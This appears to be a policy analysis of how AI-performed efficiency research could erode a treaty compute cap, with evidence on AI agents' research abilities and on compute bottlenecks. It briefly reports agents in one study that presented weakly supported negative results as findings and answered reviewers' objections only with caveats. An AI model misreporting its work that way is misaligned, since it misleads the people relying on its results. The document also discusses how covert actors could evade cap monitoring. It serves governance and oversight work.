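# Restricting the use of AI systems for algorithmic research under a compute cap

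## What a compute cap limits and what it leaves running

A compute cap is a legal limit on the total computation that anyone may use to train one AI model. Its proponents want to halt or slow the development of more capable AI. They limit computation because large-scale training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. A cap does not stop existing models from running, and one of their uses is AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that developers report their own models speed up their research. If that research finds ways to train a better model with less computation, a cap that once ruled out dangerous models may come to allow them. A restriction on AI-performed research is meant to prevent this. Research is AI-performed when an AI system rather than a person does a substantial part of proposing,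 coding, running or interpreting the experiments.

### Training, inference and weights

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights, with hundreds of billions or more in the biggest systems. Training sets the weights. A computer runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers usually start with pre-training on general data, then do post-training, which adapts the model to particular tasks or ways of answering. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or work from it, which does not change the weights.

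The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A training run uses so many that people write the total as a power of ten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest runs to date probably used more than 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros.

Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but that a single cluster of a few chips is enough to run it afterwards. The weights of the largest open-weight models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte and fit on a cheap portable disk. A government that can find every large training cluster may therefore still not know who is running which models.

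### A cap in draft form

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a compute cap as a treaty, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that expects superhuman AI built by present methods to cause human extinction. In their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition of states, and a verification authority checks that the parties comply.

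The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need prior approval. The developer must provide the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the computation, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing. These runs may use only methods on an approved list, and the authority can pause them. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. Post-training has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, and the draft counts all further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so nobody can turn an old model into a much stronger one under the general limit.

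The upper threshold is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times what the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they use computation as a proxy.

To support the rule on training, the draft requires every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (a data-centre chip made by Nvidia) to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Under realistic but optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Small training runs are therefore easy on undeclared chips, but a run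 at the cap would be impractically slow.

Inference on existing models stays legal, partly because it is useful and, in the drafters' judgement, still safe, and partly because they see no way to stop it. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many were public.

### Algorithmic progress

The computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls over time as researchers find better methods and data. This is called algorithmic progress, and research aimed at it is called efficiency research.

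Suppose training a model with some worrying ability takes 10^25 FLOP today, ten times the cap. If the requirement falls threefold each year, it drops below the cap after about two years and one month. If it falls sixtyfold each year, it drops below the cap in the seventh month. The authority could lower the cap to keep pace, but it would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. At the slower rate, the 16-chip limit would have to shrink to about five chips after one year and to fewer than two chips after the second. Scher and colleagues point out that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

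Three and sixty are roughly the ends of the published range, and they measure different things. The low figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analyzed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It estimated that the computation needed for a given score had halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which is a little under a threefold reduction a year. This figure covers only pre-training.

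The high figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, the analysis fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The median of these lines gives a sixteenfold fall in training compute per year, and a weighted average gives about sixtyfold. The post's overall estimate is lower, at twentyfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

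"Catch-up" in that title means how fast later developers can reproduce an existing ability with less computation. Frontier progress is how fast the best available ability would improve if computation stayed constant. Catch-up is probably faster in many cases, because a later developer can train on the earlier model's output (distillation) and knows from the start that the goal is attainable. For a cap that leaves existing models running, frontier progress seems more important, because the cap exists to prevent models better than any now running. Reproducing a model that people are already allowed to use adds fairly little danger, except where it puts a formerly closed model into new hands. The sixtyfold figure does not measure how fast developers could reach better models.

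There are also reasons to doubt the sixtyfold figure itself. The slopes behind it range from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* blamed the result on two unusually wasteful models, but withdrew the point after a rerun without them lowered the weighted average to 44 and left the median at 16. Two other objections remain: newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and many of them "reason" at length before answering, which shifts some of the compute from training to inference, where this method does not count it. Still, one of the post's examples is hard to reconcile with a threefold rate. About seven and a half months after the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B, a smaller Qwen model beat it using about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute, roughly a tenth of what the older model needed.

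Other estimates fall in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 38 benchmarks on one scale and estimates about sixfold a year. Separating the effect of better methods from the effect of more computation required families of models that share one training recipe, and only three families, all from Meta, had enough data. Estimates for the three ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reviews this literature in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The review gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and acknowledges that the evidence is shaky. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equivalent to about two years of ordinary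 progress.

All of these rates come from a period in which training runs were growing several-fold a year, and a cap would stop that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes: the move to the transformer and a better balance between model size and amount of data. Both help more in larger runs. If most past progress was of this kind, much of it would have been unavailable to researchers working at a fixed scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which ability stops improving once computation stops growing. It adds that researchers under a lasting limit might turn to methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

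The evidence for this scale effect is thin. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusion depends on extrapolating the curves to 10^23. Epoch AI instead attributes much of the recent gains to better data, including data generated by other models. A cap would not obviously slow that kind of progress, since generating data is inference. The historical rates are probably too high for a capped world, but nobody knows by how much.

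### One cycle of efficiency research

A researcher might start with the idea that stricter filtering of the training text would let a model learn as much from half of it. The researcher then writes the code for the filter and for a training run, and trains two small models with equal computation, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Next, the researcher checks whether the difference between them is larger than chance would explain, and whether it grows or shrinks with the size of the model. If the result looks good, the researcher runs a larger test, because many improvements disappear at scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

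| Step | Who does the thinking | Chips | Treatment under the MIRI cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | A person or a running model | Only those that run the model | None |
| Code | A person or a running model | Only those that run the model | None |
| Small experiment | A person or a running model starts and watches it | A few, for training | Free below 10^22 FLOP |
| Analysis | A person or a running model | Only those that run the model | None |
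| Larger test | A person or a running model, with more to go wrong | A large cluster, for training | Approval and listed methods only from 10^22 FLOP; banned above 10^24 |

A good enough model could replace a person at every step. Every step that involves training requires chips, but the cap restricts only the last of these steps. The draft's definition of a training run includes large-scale searches over settings, so a developer cannot avoid the cap by presenting one big search as a thousand small runs. But the definition does not obviously cover a series of small experiments on different ideas.

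Software can already run the whole research cycle. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that goes from idea to experiment to finished manuscript with no human intervention between the stages. A control program calls a language model, starts the experiments, monitors the logs and moves on when set conditions are met. One version allowed up to five experiments per project, each limited to two hours. The system shows that the steps can be chained together, but not that the results are worth having. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes a range of automation, from a model that only suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every stage, and predicts that people may shift towards checking whether the experiments were designed and run correctly.

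### Why a ban on human researchers is not enough

Scher and colleagues saw that a cap alone would become less effective over time, so their draft also restricts research that would make general AI more capable or much cheaper to train. Enforcement would rely largely on monitoring people. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, few enough for intelligence agencies to track and inspectors to interview. They also count on whistleblowers from this group. Inspectors would also check the medium-sized training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

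Suppose one of the models still running is research-capable, meaning that it can do this work with little human help. An operator with a copy of the weights and a cluster just under the 16-chip limit could have it propose ideas, write code and analyse results, all of which is inference. The small experiments would stay below 10^22 FLOP. The work could go ahead without any of the country's known experts, in which case the interviews would turn up nothing. Only the larger test would need a big cluster or a long wait, and by then the operator might have learned a good deal that could inform it. How far one small cluster could get depends on how much computation the experiments need.

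A treaty can easily ban a kind of research regardless of who or what performs it, but violations are harder to detect. Barnett, also at MIRI, concludes that restrictions focused on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can automate the research. Governments would then have to monitor inference too, either by detecting forbidden work or by confirming that chips run only approved models, and they would have to include small clusters that the draft leaves alone. Scher and colleagues agree. They intend their draft to take effect before anyone trains a model that can substantially automate AI development, and they write that controls on inference would need more invasive measures than they propose. Allowing existing models to keep running is therefore safe if the halt comes before such a model exists, but doubtful if it comes after.

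Anyone drafting a restriction for the second case has to work out how much of the research cycle existing models can do, and how soon that would make it possible to train dangerous models within the cap. The drafter must also decide exactly what to prohibit, since writing and debugging training code takes much the same skills as writing and debugging any other software. Lastly, the drafter must consider whether anyone could detect a breach, both on the computers that inspectors know about and on those they don't.

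## What existing AI systems can do in efficiency research

The models that exist when a compute cap takes effect would do nearly all of the AI-performed research under it, and some of the strongest are not on public sale. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's observation that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

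Efficiency research includes at least three kinds of work. The easiest for AI is making existing training code run faster, for instance by rewriting a slow step that leaves chips idle. Improving training methods or data so that a model learns as much from fewer operations is harder, and finding new architectures (basic model designs) seems to be hardest.

Faster code barely changes what a developer can train under a cap counted in FLOP, because it mostly performs the same number of operations in less time. Better methods, data and architectures weaken the cap more because they reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability.

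Much of the difference in difficulty comes from how easily a program can score the result. It can score faster code by timing it, and a new data filter by doing a short training run, at least at small scale. A new architecture may look worse than the old one until somebody has spent months tuning it, so a researcher has to judge early on whether it is worth that effort.

### Faster training code

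The clearest measurements come from *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The new model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

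The 52-fold speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code left, so real training runs will not speed up by that much. Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a real-world gain and considers comparisons between models, and with a person on the same task, more informative. The human figure covers only eight hours of work, and a specialist with several weeks would presumably get well past a fourfold speed-up. Still, within a year the models went from slightly below what a skilled person achieves in a working day to far above it.

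In a November 2026 video for investors, transcribed by the software developer Willison (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown described using Mythos to get Claude running on AMD chips, which were new to the company. Moving to a new type of chip had previously taken dozens of engineers several months. According to Brown, Mythos got Claude running in three days with almost no human help, and wrote or adapted nearly all the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip. This is a company's account of itself during a share offering, and getting a model to run is easier than getting a large training run to work. But writing kernels is a scarce skill, and a covert project with unfamiliar chips would need it.

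There is a limit to how much this kind of work can weaken the cap. The MIRI draft's figure of two years for 16 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP implies about 10^15 FLOP per second per chip. The H100's peak is about 2 × 10^15 per second, even with low-precision 8-bit arithmetic, so perfect code would cut the two years to one at most. The larger effect is probably indirect, because faster code reduces the compute time each small experiment takes, which helps anyone looking for better methods.

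### Better training methods and data

Most public tests of this work have the same form. The tester gives an agent, an AI system that can write and run code over many steps, a small training task with a fixed score. The agent tries one change after another and keeps whatever raises the score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe several such tests:

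- In Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built in 2026, an agent edits the training code of a small transformer in a short loop, and a program scores each of many trials.
- The company Prime Intellect ran a large automated search on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality in the least time. It reports that its agents beat its human baseline.
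- PostTrainBench gives agents a fixed amount of time to post-train small language models, then scores the models on question answering.
- MLS-Bench asks agents to improve known machine-learning methods and compares the results with those of human experts, while limiting how much of the code the agents may change.

These results suggest that agents can already do useful work on small models when somebody supplies the target. It is less clear how much of that work would weaken a compute cap. The speedrun measures time, so a win may come from faster code, a better training method, or both. Many improvements also disappear at scale, and an agent that tries thousands of changes against one small benchmark is quite likely to find some that help only on that benchmark.

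Anthropic's April 2026 demonstration went further because the agents also chose what to try. They worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance alone (0%) and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. Claude agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computation.

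Anthropic says that the agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. The agents also had about ten times as many hours as the two researchers, if each researcher worked a 40-hour week. The most important limit here is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The topic was safety, which some drafters would exempt from a restriction. But the daily work of proposing a change to training, testing it, and keeping or dropping it is the same in efficiency research, so an agent that can do one can very likely do the other.

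There is less evidence that developers have put AI-found improvements into their large models. Kirgis and colleagues mention OpenAI's July 2026 claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. They point out that this claim does not appear in the 81-page system card, the document in which OpenAI describes the model's abilities and risks. Even if the claim is true, saving researchers' time does not show that Luna needed less computation.

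Brown's talk to investors is more informative. He described compute multipliers, Anthropic's term for the gains that efficiency research aims at. A fourfold multiplier lets a developer train the same model with 25 units of computation instead of 100. According to Willison's transcript, Brown said that Claude "will be able to discover compute multipliers entirely by itself". He used the future tense, although investors would have liked to hear that Claude had already done so. Claude may well contribute to the multipliers that Anthropic finds now, but it apparently does not find them alone.

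### New architectures and other open-ended research

The evidence on whether AI systems can invent new architectures is indirect. A test that uses a fixed metric and permits only a narrow range of changes cannot show whether an agent would have come up with the transformer. Researchers have instead tested the more general ability to take an open question, choose an approach, and recognise when the approach has failed.

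Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two research papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings even with full access to the web. Each paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, graded the agents' answers as they would a conference submission. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and additional credit for chips.

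The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers failed. They scored 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, and the graders were confident in their verdicts. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions close to those in the original papers. But they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, got negative results that the data were too weak to support, and presented them as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, who never recommended acceptance. When these reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, the agents responded by adding caveats.

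Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's writing and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating the test on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own Codex software, produced nearly all the same failures, so a poor choice of software probably doesn't fully explain them. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with the newer models Opus 5 and Fable 5, which could change the result.

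The experiment may also understate the danger to a cap. Neither paper was about training efficiency, and someone trying to get around a cap doesn't need a publishable paper, only a change that reliably reduces the compute needed for training, even if nobody can explain why it works. The failures are therefore more relevant to new architectures than to the search for better training settings, where a score can replace some of the missing judgement.

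Anthropic tested judgement on a smaller scale. It collected 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 in which one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour. Various Claude models saw the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%. This comparison favoured the models because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher went wrong. On 127 other moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude seems much more useful for catching a researcher's mistakes than for replacing a researcher who is doing well.

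How much this missing judgement matters depends on where progress comes from. Anthropic argues that ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* instead attributes most of the measured gains to just two changes, one of them the transformer. If progress under a cap depends on rare ideas, current models would speed it up only modestly, and watching the small number of human experts would still be worthwhile. If it depends on a steady supply of small improvements, current models could do a large part of the work.

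### How much research developers hand over to AI

Tests of single tasks do not show what happens when thousands of agents work alongside experienced staff. Nearly all the evidence on that comes from AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the companies' disclosures as patchy and voluntary, and concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

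Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, is the most systematic attempt. It uses a scale from Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), which breaks the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. The last column below applies the scale to the earlier example of a researcher who wants to know whether stricter filtering of training text helps.

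| Level | What the AI system does | In the filtering example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | The researcher works alone |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups or brainstorming | It finds earlier papers on filtering |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything | It drafts parts of the filter |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | It writes the filter and training code; the researcher decides what to compare |
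| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises and approves | It receives the question and returns a tested answer |
| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | It also thinks of the question and puts the result to use |

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a news article on the index, reports that Claude "led" under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at exactly level 3. No measured area had reached level 5.

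Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models assigned the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that no standard method exists. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change in ability. A task moves from level 3 to level 4 when staff stop directing every step, which they may do partly because they have come to trust the tool. The index also covers all of Anthropic's AI development, including work that has little to do with efficiency.

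Even so, level 4 matters a great deal for a restriction, because someone could break the rule without fully autonomous AI. One competent person who can ask sensible questions and check the answers could direct many agents, and a single supervisor is much harder for inspectors to find than a laboratory full of researchers.

OpenAI's figures give some idea of how much supervision agents need. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes of its researchers' requests. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least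 one human intervention. This figure excludes failed tasks, so the share of all such tasks that agents completed without help was even lower. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, although a plan is also much shorter than the code that carries it out.

Anthropic reports a higher rate of unaided success. On the most open-ended coding tasks its staff set, Claude succeeded without corrections 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged these sessions too. The two companies sort and score tasks differently, so the figures do not show that one company's agents are better. OpenAI says success rates on its researchers' tasks generally rose from January to July, but the technology writer Ramez Naam, in a September 2026 essay, interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

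This activity has a smaller effect on progress than on output. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a survey of 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, also says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

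In November 2026, METR published its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, after Anthropic let it see internal data and interview staff. According to thezvi, METR found that the models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. METR measured improvement with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. In an earlier assessment, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace, so METR's estimate is a considerable change. The estimate depends partly on unreleased models, and someone looking only at the public ones could still argue that the rate was steady apart from a single jump with Mythos.

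Outsiders cannot check this well because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, including the analysis of what might slow research down. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replies that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He adds that METR does not think AI can yet independently make the most important contributions to model training.

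A doubled pace of research at Anthropic would not carry over directly to a world with a compute cap. Anthropic has expert staff to set research directions and large computing clusters to test the results. Someone violating the cap might have neither, and it is uncertain how much a shortage of compute slows research.

### How a frozen model can become a better researcher

The best-known trend in AI ability can't be used to predict progress after a cap. Anthropic cites METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human would need. This length rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later, and Mythos Preview reached at least sixteen hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. But every point on this trend is a newly trained model,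 and a cap would stop the largest new training runs, so further improvement would have to come by other means.

An agent consists of a model and the software around it, which gives the model instructions, stores its notes, runs its code and controls when it tries again. Both people and agents can improve an agent by rewriting this software, without changing the model's weights. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the projects that Kirgis and colleagues list, coding agents modify their own code, and the system keeps the versions that score well on programming tests. AIDE2, by the company Weco, similarly modifies the tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop. It tests each change on separate benchmarks, which guards somewhat against improvements that work only on the original task.

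More running time also helps if the agent uses it well, because the agent can run more experiments and spend longer on each decision. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues finished with hours left and less than half of their model budget spent, though they could see how much of each remained and had been told to use it. Giving them a month would probably have made little difference. Software that forces an agent to go back and try something new might help more.

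Running more copies of an agent is the easiest improvement for anyone who has the chips. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Copies can explore different ideas in parallel and share what they find, as they did in the experiment on weak supervision, but they tend to have the same blind spots. If one agent cannot tell a promising direction from a dead end, neither can a thousand copies, and someone else has to sort their proposals. This hardly matters when a program can do the sorting, because one good result in a thousand is enough.

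The last route is further training below the cap, which does change the weights. At the MIRI draft's rate of 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP, an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could use up the draft's post-training allowance of 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days. A developer could use it to train the model to do research, by giving it thousands of small experiments and rewarding the changes that worked. Such training needs a reliable score, so it should improve the model's search for better methods more than its choice of research direction. A very large model could also be hard to train on so few chips, regardless of the total FLOP.

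Nobody has published a good estimate of how far all this could take a frozen model. The rise from 51% to 64% on Anthropic's test of next steps came from newer models, and outsiders cannot tell how much was due to larger training runs and how much to post-training that a cap might allow. Anthropic is unsure whether good research judgement will appear with further training or needs a new idea. Testing a model on the day a cap begins therefore gives a minimum for what it will later be able to do.

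### Planning assumptions for each kind of work

Anyone drafting a restriction in late 2026 should assume that the best existing models can speed up training code at least as well as skilled engineers, with almost no human help. A restriction could do little to stop this, but it probably does not need to, because the hardware limits how fast the code can run.

It is safer to assume that agents can search for better training methods and data on small models by themselves, and that a person is still useful for choosing the target and deciding which results deserve a larger test. A restriction could prevent the most progress in this area, because the work lowers the FLOP needed for a given ability, existing models are already fairly good at it, and better tools, extra copies and permitted post-training would make them better. It is uncertain how many of the gains would carry over to large models.

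Developing new architectures probably still requires capable people. That judgement rests on two rejected papers, one company's test of its own models, and the companies' statements about what their staff still do, so a treaty should not depend on it for long. The verification authority could repeat the open-ended tests every few months on the strongest frozen models with the newest tools, and tighten the rules on inference if the agents begin to pass.

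## How quickly AI-performed research would weaken a cap

A model that can search for better training methods by itself still needs chips to test them. Researchers disagree about how much this holds it back. Some think that computation for experiments is the scarce input, so a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Others think that good researchers can manage with fewer and smaller experiments, so more research labour would keep speeding up progress. How long a compute cap stays effective depends heavily on who is right. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, writes that nobody has publicly established how severe the bottleneck is, and Tadepalli, who presented a model in October 2026, leaves the question to future research.

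### What past innovations cost to develop

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 pre-training innovations behind two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the computation used to train every model in the original paper and noted what hardware the researchers had. Limiting total operations to the training computation of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model (around 10^21 FLOP), would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would limiting hardware to eight H100s. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, eight H100s perform 10^21 FLOP in a day and a half.

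The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP to develop, on one machine with eight chips of an older type. Under the MIRI draft, anyone could do a single training run almost 250 times as large without approval. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation in total, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading a large model over many chips, was developed on the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

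Barnett concludes that caps on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His figures leave out failed experiments that were never published and later tests at larger scale, so the innovations took more compute than he lists. But even if an innovation listed at 10^21 FLOP really took a hundred times as much, eight H100s could do the work in about five months. The researchers also had little reason to save compute, and would probably have managed with less if they had to.

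Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the total used to develop each one grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If this continued to 2028, the median total would reach 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware would be about 1,000 H100s. Researchers with more hardware used more computation, so part of this growth may reflect the hardware available rather than need, but it is unclear how much.

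An innovation can take little computation to develop but bring a large benefit only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares methods by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times less computation a new method needs to match an old one. The transformer's gain over the LSTM, an older architecture, was about 8-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one, and about 350-fold when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The paper argues that limits on computation could make important innovations harder to discover, because their gains look modest in small experiments.

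The transformer is only partly an example of this, since an 8-fold gain is already easy to notice. Under a cap, researchers would be more likely to miss a method that does worse than its alternatives in small runs but better in large ones. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is about 77 times the scale to which the paper extrapolates, so many methods that need scale would still work under it. The cap would end the further gains that come from making runs larger every year.

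### Can research labour replace computation?

Suppose a laboratory gets ten times as many researchers but no more chips. The added researchers' thinking replaces some of the computation if they can pick better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn from smaller ones, but they add very little if every idea needs a fixed amount of testing.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computation, a cost-minimising laboratory raises its computation per researcher by σ%. When σ is zero, research needs the two inputs in a fixed ratio, like one driver for each lorry. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of either one limits how far research can progress, however much of the other is available. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes and there is no such limit.

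*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the wages, headcounts and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using two versions of the same model. In the baseline version, the inputs are people and research computation, and the estimate is 2.58, which would make them strong substitutes. In the other version, the inputs are people and the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimate is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that the inputs are needed in fixed proportions.

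The versions disagree because computation became much cheaper relative to wages and companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution, but the largest models grew so fast that the price of one experiment near their size rose faster than wages.

The data cannot settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research computation was always one third of training computation, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90% of the computation for research and development and final training runs took 10%. If the true ratio was constant, using the wrong value would not distort the estimate of σ, but if it changed over the decade, the estimate could be badly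 distorted. That later paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

The need for near-frontier experiments would hold back AI-performed research less under a cap, because the largest legal run stays at 10^24 FLOP. An experiment at 1% of that size takes 10^22 FLOP, or about a week on 16 H100s. Someone trying to build a dangerous model under the cap needs methods that work at 10^24 FLOP, and can test them with far less compute than a company preparing a run a thousand times larger.

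Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note by the researcher Tom Davidson, replies to the bottleneck argument in its mathematical form. If Y is the pace of progress, E is computation for experiments and L is research labour, and all three equal 1 today, then

Y = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

When ρ is negative and E stays at 1, Y cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ), however large L becomes. One estimate for American manufacturing puts σ at 0.7, or ρ at about −0.4, which gives a ceiling of roughly six times today's pace. The table shows the formula's results for smaller increases in labour.

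| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |

Forethought thinks the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. Estimates from the wider economy usually come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, so applying them to a thousandfold increase extrapolates far beyond the data. They also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the median one. Better algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments of a given quality on the same chips.

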